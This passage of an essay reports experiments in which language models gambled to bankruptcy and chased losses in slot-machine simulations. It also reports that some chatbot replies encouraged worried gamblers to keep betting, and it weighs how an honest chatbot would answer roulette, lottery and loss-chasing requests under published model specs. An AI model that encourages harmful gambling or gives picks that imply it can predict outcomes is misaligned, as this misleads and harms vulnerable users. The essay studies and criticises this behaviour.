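The effect was larger when Lee and colleagues also told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. With variable betting, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero, and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two OpenAI models did not go bankrupt in this experiment with or without the instruction.

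### Counting phrases about control

Lee and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for signs of the mistaken beliefs that human gamblers have. One of their lists contained 30 search patterns for four kinds of belief, based on the definitions behind questionnaires for gamblers.

| Belief | Examples of wording that counted |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | "my strategy", beating or outsmarting the machine, "carefully chosen" |
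| Gambler's fallacy | a win is "overdue", "the law of averages" |
| Credit for wins, excuses for losses | "good call", "bad luck" |
| Inability to stop | needing to win money back, "one more" spin |

All six models used such wording more often when the prompt asked for a target, with increases ranging from 4 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B to 45 in GPT-4.1 mini. The request for a target might have prompted some of the phrases, so Lee and colleagues repeated the count without four patterns that could have come from the request. The increase then ranged from 3 to 42 points. Phrases about control and about being unable to stop accounted for most of the increase.

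Some of the models' explanations resemble an illusion of control. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had won two rounds with $5 bets and lost two with $10 bets, and suggested that smaller bets might help, as if its choice of stake could affect the result. In other games, the same model described three or four losses in a row as a possible "cold streak". With a 30% chance of winning each round, a player will lose three rounds in a row 34% of the time. The "cold streak" explanation is closer to an illusion of predictability, because it treats past losses as a sign of what will happen next.

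A search for phrases can't reliably distinguish these mistakes from sensible reasoning. It would count "My plan is to stop now" as a sign of the illusion of control. In a passage published as an example of a model trying to recover its losses, GPT-4.1 mini mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses but warns that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the search measures wording and that human readers have not validated it.

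Longer games also give a model more opportunities to use a phrase. Using another list of phrases, Lee and colleagues found that a target increased talk of recovering losses in all six models when they counted whole games, but in only four when they counted individual decisions after a loss. Asking a model to estimate its chance of winning before each bet would test more directly whether it expects to beat the odds.

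### From playing to advising

A model's bets in a simulation do not show what it would advise a person to do. In the slot-machine prompt, the model is a casino player with pretend money and must choose whether to bet or stop. When a gambler asks it a question, the model is an adviser, and its developers may have trained it to be more careful with users' money. Researchers could compare a model's bets with its advice by giving it the same balance and results in both roles.

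Other experiments suggest the answers could differ. In the charity experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 was far more generous when it split the prize itself than when it advised people. GPT-4o seems to have given sensible advice in Bagnari de Seabra's card game, but it had instructions to consider expected winnings.

There is also some evidence that models make mistakes outside casino games. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on management decisions and found each of 30 human biases in at least some of the models. In one test, a model decided what share of a budget to spend on a project, with or without first reading an irrelevant percentage. A model could plausibly bring such biases to a question about gambling, but these tests also asked the models to make decisions, not give advice.

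Lee and colleagues looked for a general tendency to bet boldly in two of the models that played the slot machine. They measured how each model's internal activity before unusually bold bets differed from its activity before unusually cautious ones, then added that difference to the activity during play. Both models raised their stakes more than they did after random changes of the same size. In Gemma 2 9B, a change based on one game affected decisions in other games as predicted in seven of ten tests, one short of the eight that Lee and colleagues had set as a pass mark. The tendency therefore seems to carry over only partly, even between games.

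The treatment professionals' study is more direct evidence about advice, because the models were answering messages written from a gambler's point of view. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are larger models from the same families as two of those that played the slot machine. The professionals complained that some replies encouraged more gambling, so the problem can appear in advice as well as in play.

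## How an honest chatbot should answer five gambling requests

A chatbot that encourages a worried gambler to keep betting is giving bad advice. It is less obvious what, if anything, is wrong with answering "red" when a player asks for the next roulette colour. The rules developers publish for how their models should behave are general, but they offer a standard for judging such answers.

### What developers ask of their models

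OpenAI revised its rules for its models, called the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is unsure of. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

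Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A player who has just said that red is due presumably wants the chatbot to say red.

OpenAI limits how far a model should go in protecting people from their own choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. Mowshowitz finds the new rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

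The October 2025 version has detailed examples that are still useful, though OpenAI may have changed some of them since. In that version, OpenAI (2025) says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth is a kind of lying. It also rules out white lies meant to make someone feel better. But a model may make things up when the user has no reason to expect the truth, such as when a writer wants invented statistics for a satirical article.

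Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the aim as a model that is genuinely helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes and praises a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to meet "substantially higher" standards of honesty than people usually expect of each other.

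These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A betting company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model could also weaken the rules, because the 2025 version makes honesty a default that developers can explicitly override. In one example, a company tells its bot, Fred, to deflect questions about which model it is based on, and OpenAI expects the bot to comply. A casino might therefore get its assistant to present arbitrary colours as expert tips. But OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies, so the casino would risk action against its account.

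### How a true answer can mislead

Suppose a player asks which colour the roulette ball will land on next, and a chatbot replies, "My pick is red." The reply contains no false statement, but people normally assume that an answer is relevant to their question, so the player can reasonably conclude that the chatbot has some reason to expect red. Philosophers of language call such an unstated message an implicature.

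A hedged prediction such as "I think red, but I could be wrong" still suggests that the guess has some value. OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommends phrases such as "I think" when a model has a leading guess that may well be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. A model asked about a fair roulette wheel has no leading guess between red and black.

Refusing can create the same false belief. A player who reads "I'm not allowed to give gambling tips" may think the chatbot has a useful tip but isn't allowed to share it. The reply "Nobody can predict the next spin" is just as short and doesn't suggest that such a tip exists.

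Stating the odds is of limited help, because it doesn't tell the player whether the chatbot's tip improves them. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, the chance of rain might be 80% on days when a good forecaster predicts it. Similarly, someone who reads "Red. It has a 48.6% chance" could take 48.6% as the chance for people without the tip, and assume that the chatbot's choice does better. The chatbot has given P(red) but not P(red | chatbot says red). The two are equal on a fair wheel, but a player who believes that the chatbot can foresee the spin will think the second is higher.

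An honest answer has to describe how reliable the pick is, such as "my picks are right no more often than anyone else's". The 2025 Spec discourages models from putting percentages on their own uncertainty unless someone asks, but a chatbot can still give the odds, because 18/37 is a property of the roulette wheel rather than a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The chatbot must also be truthful about how it made the pick. When a user insists that a model take a side in a debate, one of OpenAI's approved replies is a joke that it is "flipping an imaginary coin", which makes clear that the choice is arbitrary. But a chatbot that writes "I chose these numbers at random" may be wrong, since language models tend to favour certain numbers. "Arbitrary" is the safer word unless the chatbot has run a random number generator.

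### Six lottery numbers for fun

Someone who asks for six lottery numbers for fun has not asked for a prediction. The person needs six numbers, and any six will do. A good reply could be:

> 3, 8, 9, 27, 41 and 44. They come from a random number generator, so they're as likely as any others. Good luck!

The second sentence is true only if the chatbot has used a generator. Using one would also make it less likely that thousands of users receive the same line and have to share a jackpot. The chatbot could honestly leave the sentence out, because the words "for fun" suggest that the person isn't relying on the chatbot to predict the numbers.

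In a lottery with six numbers from 1 to 49, a line has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot, but the chatbot does not need to mention this unprompted. One of the 2025 Spec's examples of condescension is telling someone who calls Massachusetts their favourite state that it is technically a commonwealth. A lecture on the odds would be similarly tiresome for someone who wants to spend €2 on a ticket. OpenAI has since retired most of its detailed style guidance, so this example may no longer be in the Spec, but the point about tone still seems right.

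A request for "winning numbers" calls for a different answer from a request for just numbers, because it assumes the chatbot can predict the draw. When the Powerball winner Carrie Edwards asked ChatGPT for "winning numbers", it began its reply with "Luck is luck", which corrected that premise without a lecture. It then gave her five lines, which is harder to defend because each line costs money to play. A chatbot should give one line unless the person asks for more.

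### The next roulette colour

A request for the next colour is harder because the wording asks for a prediction, even if the player only wants help choosing. The chatbot can give that help and correct the possible misunderstanding in one reply:

> Red, if you'd like me to choose. I can't predict the spin, though, and black is just as likely.

If the chatbot picks a colour and says the choice is arbitrary, the player gets a tie-breaker and learns that no forecast is possible. The worst reply would add a reason, such as "red, because black has come up four times", which would repeat the gambler's fallacy and make an arbitrary choice look like analysis.

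If the same player asks for a colour on each of the next thirty spins, the chatbot could name one without the caveat most of the time. It should repeat the caveat when the player starts to treat its calls as evidence that it can predict the spins, for instance if the player writes, "You're on fire, what's next?" Omitting the caveat at that point would withhold information the player needs.

A player might also ask the chatbot to play a psychic and reveal a lucky colour. Under the 2025 rules, this is close to the satirical article, since the player has set up a game of make-believe and can't reasonably expect the truth. The chatbot could say that the spirits favour black. If the player then asks whether to bet €500, the chatbot should drop the role and answer the question.

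### Whether doubling after each loss works

Unlike the next colour, the value of a betting system is something a chatbot can work out. Suppose a player bets 1 unit on red, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops after the first win or after ten losses. The ten possible stakes add up to

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 1,023 units.

Whenever red comes up, the player ends with a profit of 1 unit. For example, a win on the fourth bet pays 8 units after losses of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The player risks 1,023 units to win 1.

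On a single-zero wheel, each bet loses with probability 19/37, so the chance of ten losses in a row is (19/37)¹⁰, or about 0.13%. The average result is

0.99872 × 1 − 0.00128 × 1,023 = −0.31 units.

This is the usual 2.7% of the average total stake, which is about 11.3 units. The doubling only replaces frequent small losses with a rare large one.

A longer series of bets makes the large loss rarer but lowers the average result, which is 1 − (38/37)^*n* for up to *n* bets.

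| Maximum number of bets | Units at risk | Chance of losing them all | Average result in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51.4% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 13.5% | −0.08 |
| 6 | 63 | 1.8% | −0.17 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.13% | −0.31 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.005% | −0.49 |

No player has the unlimited money that the system's defenders sometimes say would guarantee success, and casinos usually limit the stake. At a table with a 500-unit limit, the player could not place the tenth bet.

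The system is also not a safe way to build up money slowly, though a player may think it is. Someone who always starts again at 1 unit must complete 1,023 attempts without ever losing ten times in a row to turn 1,023 units into 2,046, and the chance of this is about 27%. A single bet of all 1,023 units on red has a 48.6% chance of doubling the money. The slow method does worse because the player bets far more money in total.

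A short answer doesn't need all of this:

> No. You'd win €1 nearly every time, which is why it seems to work. But about one attempt in 784 ends with ten losses in a row and costs you €1,023. On average you lose 31 cents per attempt.

The chatbot should not tell the player that the system will fail tonight, because it probably won't. A player who reads that warning and then wins twenty times in a row has reason to distrust the chatbot and trust the system.

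The answer should also stay the same if the player argues. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A chatbot can acknowledge that twenty wins must have been fun without changing its figure for the average loss.

### Three correct calls and the rent

In the fourth request, a player writes, "You were right three times, should I bet my rent?" The chance that three colour calls are all correct is (18/37)³, or 11.5%. Of every thousand people who ask for three calls, about 115 will get three correct ones, and only they can send this message.

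One of the 2025 Spec's examples concerns a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. OpenAI's suggested reply asks whether there were times when the newscasters didn't mention anything the user was thinking. That is a good way to check most coincidences, but it would not help here, because a player with three correct calls has no misses to remember. The misses happened to other people, so the chatbot has to supply them:

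> No, I couldn't foresee any of those spins. About one in nine people who ask me for three colours will see me get all three right by luck, and my next call is no better than a guess. You'd have a 51% chance of losing the whole rent.

When a player bets €900 of rent money, the house edge costs only €24 on average. That figure is accurate, but a chatbot that gave it alone would mislead the player, because nobody who makes this bet loses €24. The player either wins €900 or loses all the rent money. The chance of losing is more useful than the average because the two outcomes would affect the player's life so differently.

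Such a direct "no" is consistent with OpenAI's guidance, which calls for plain answers to questions with no valid opposing view. The model in the 2025 Spec is less direct in some other examples. Asked whether to buy a particular company's shares, it offers information and suggests speaking to a professional. Asked whether to break up with a boyfriend, it replies that only the user can decide. Those cases differ from the rent bet because shares can be a good purchase and the user knows more about the boyfriend than the model does, whereas the player has no private information about the wheel. Replying "Only you can decide whether to bet your rent" would imply that three correct calls might be a good reason to bet it.

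Answering "no" leaves the decision to the player, who asked for an opinion. If the player replies that the money is already on the table, the chatbot can repeat the one fact that matters and then stop. Under the 2025 Spec, models should raise such a concern briefly and respectfully, then respect the person's decision once they understand the concern.

### Winning back a loss

Suppose a player has lost €500, has €500 left, and asks for help winning the loss back at roulette. The player plans to bet on red until the money doubles or runs out. The chance of success depends on the size of the bets.

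| Size of each bet | Chance of winning €500 before losing €500 |
|---|---|
| €10 | 6% |
| €50 | 37% |
| €100 | 43% |
| €500 | 49% |

Small bets do badly because the player needs many of them, and the house edge applies to every one. No betting plan can raise the chance of finishing with €1,000 to 50%. The player finishes with either €1,000 or nothing, so a 50% chance would mean finishing with €500 on average, and the house edge keeps the average below that.

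The literal answer to "What gives me the best chance?" is to bet everything on one spin, which is also the fastest way to lose the remaining €500. The player mainly needs to understand that failure is more likely than success whatever the bet, and an honest chatbot can explain this without ranking the stakes. If the player asks specifically which bet size is best, concealing the answer would be deceptive, so the chatbot should give it along with the 51% chance of ending down €1,000.

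Chasing losses can work, though many people would tell the player it never does. Someone who has lost €500 and has €3,500 in savings could bet €500 on red, then €1,000, then €2,000, stopping after the first win. This recovers the €500 about 86% of the time and loses the whole €3,500 the other 14%. A person who has chased losses successfully before will recognize the first outcome, so a chatbot has to describe both to give a truthful warning.

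The request may also be a sign of distress. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI asks models to acknowledge people's feelings in discussions of mental health, avoid judging them, and mention help where appropriate. A reply might be:

> I'm sorry. That's a lot to lose in one evening. With €500 left, you're more likely to lose it than to win everything back, whichever bets you choose. The odds will be the same tomorrow, so you don't give anything up by stopping now. If stopping feels hard, I can help you block gambling sites or find a helpline.

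The suggestion to wait is similar to OpenAI's advice about the angry email. It gives the person time to reconsider without assuming they will change their mind.

The 2026 revision adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. If someone wrote last week that they had lost their savings gambling, even a cheerful request for lottery numbers deserves a different reply. But one remark about a bad night at the casino shouldn't turn every later question about cards into a conversation about addiction.

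### Preachy warnings and borrowed authority

People who dislike caveats can point out that the typical player is an adult doing something legal. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and does not want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. A chatbot that attaches a warning to every mention of roulette implies that the player has not thought about the risk. A player who has skipped the same warning thirty times will also probably skip it when it matters. Letting a chatbot pick an arbitrary colour does not increase the player's expected loss if the stake stays the same.

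The other side worries that people already trust AI when they start the conversation, as the experiments based on Newcomb's problem suggest, and that they apply this trust to confident answers. A chatbot that says "red" without comment doesn't create the trust, but it lets the player extend it to a prediction about a roulette wheel. The chatbot usually can't see the stake, so it can't tell a €2 bet from a €200 one. If it happens to be right three times, the player may remember that it never said it was guessing.

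Defenders of the plain answer can reply that most players know roulette is random, so the caveat bothers many people for the sake of a few. Nobody knows how large that minority is. Their opponents can answer that "I can't predict the spin" takes about a second to read, and that even a small share of a popular chatbot's users is a lot of people.

Much of this disagreement disappears if "gambling can be harmful" and "this pick is arbitrary" are treated as different kinds of caveat. The first is about the player's behaviour, and an adult who didn't ask for an opinion on it can fairly find it preachy. The second describes the quality of the advice without judging gambling, and players need it to make an informed choice about following a tip. Respect for autonomy is a good reason for a chatbot to omit the first caveat, but if anything it favours including the second.

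A chatbot should still sometimes warn about the bet itself. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model watching live video of someone cooking should stay silent when the person walks away from a lit stove, but speak up when dark smoke rises from the pan. The example concerns physical danger, but the same approach suits gambling. A chatbot needn't comment on a few spins at a fixed stake, but it should warn a user who is betting rent money or trying to recover losses.

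A warning should also be specific. In another example, someone asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. OpenAI rejects the reply "You're going to hurt yourself holding the knife like that!" because it gives no direction. "Please gamble responsibly" has the same weakness, since it gives no information about the odds or the pick and suggests nothing the player could do.

### Whether a caveat changes behaviour

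The case for caveats is weaker if people ignore them. The experiments on lottery cards and coin predictions provide some indirect evidence on whether they do, and suggest that different disclosures affect different beliefs.

Stating the odds made the students in Chodzyńska and Polak's study less hopeful, but they were still far too hopeful. They had nothing to bet, so it is unclear whether knowing the odds would also have made them bet less.

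In the coin experiment by Powdthavee and colleagues, explaining that the predictions were arbitrary had the clearest effect on students who had seen an impressive record. This is encouraging for the rent request, where the player has seen three correct calls. But those students studied a diagram of the method before they bet, which is much more explanation than a few words in a chat.

A disclosure can also barely reduce a chatbot's influence, as Greubel and colleagues found when they told people about a bank's financial interest in the choice of fund. Those people had an argument about fees to consider, which may have convinced them regardless of who made it. A roulette tip has no argument behind it, so an honest caveat might reduce the tip's influence more. But the caveat could also backfire, if admitting its limits makes the player trust the chatbot, and therefore its picks, more.

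None of these experiments put a caveat in a chatbot's reply and then measured how much people bet. A trial could randomly assign roulette players to four versions of the same tip: the colour alone, the colour with its odds, the colour with a statement that the pick is arbitrary, and the colour with both. Players would estimate their chance of winning and choose a stake, as in the proposed trial of AI, human and dice predictions. The researchers could make the trial relevant to the fourth request by adding the caveats only after a player had seen three correct calls.

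Because half the players would see the odds and half would see the statement about the pick, the same players could be used to test both disclosures. Under the same assumptions as that trial, about 1,120 players would be enough to detect a 10% change in the average stake from either disclosure. Testing whether one disclosure works better when players also see the other would take about four times as many players, for a difference of the same size.
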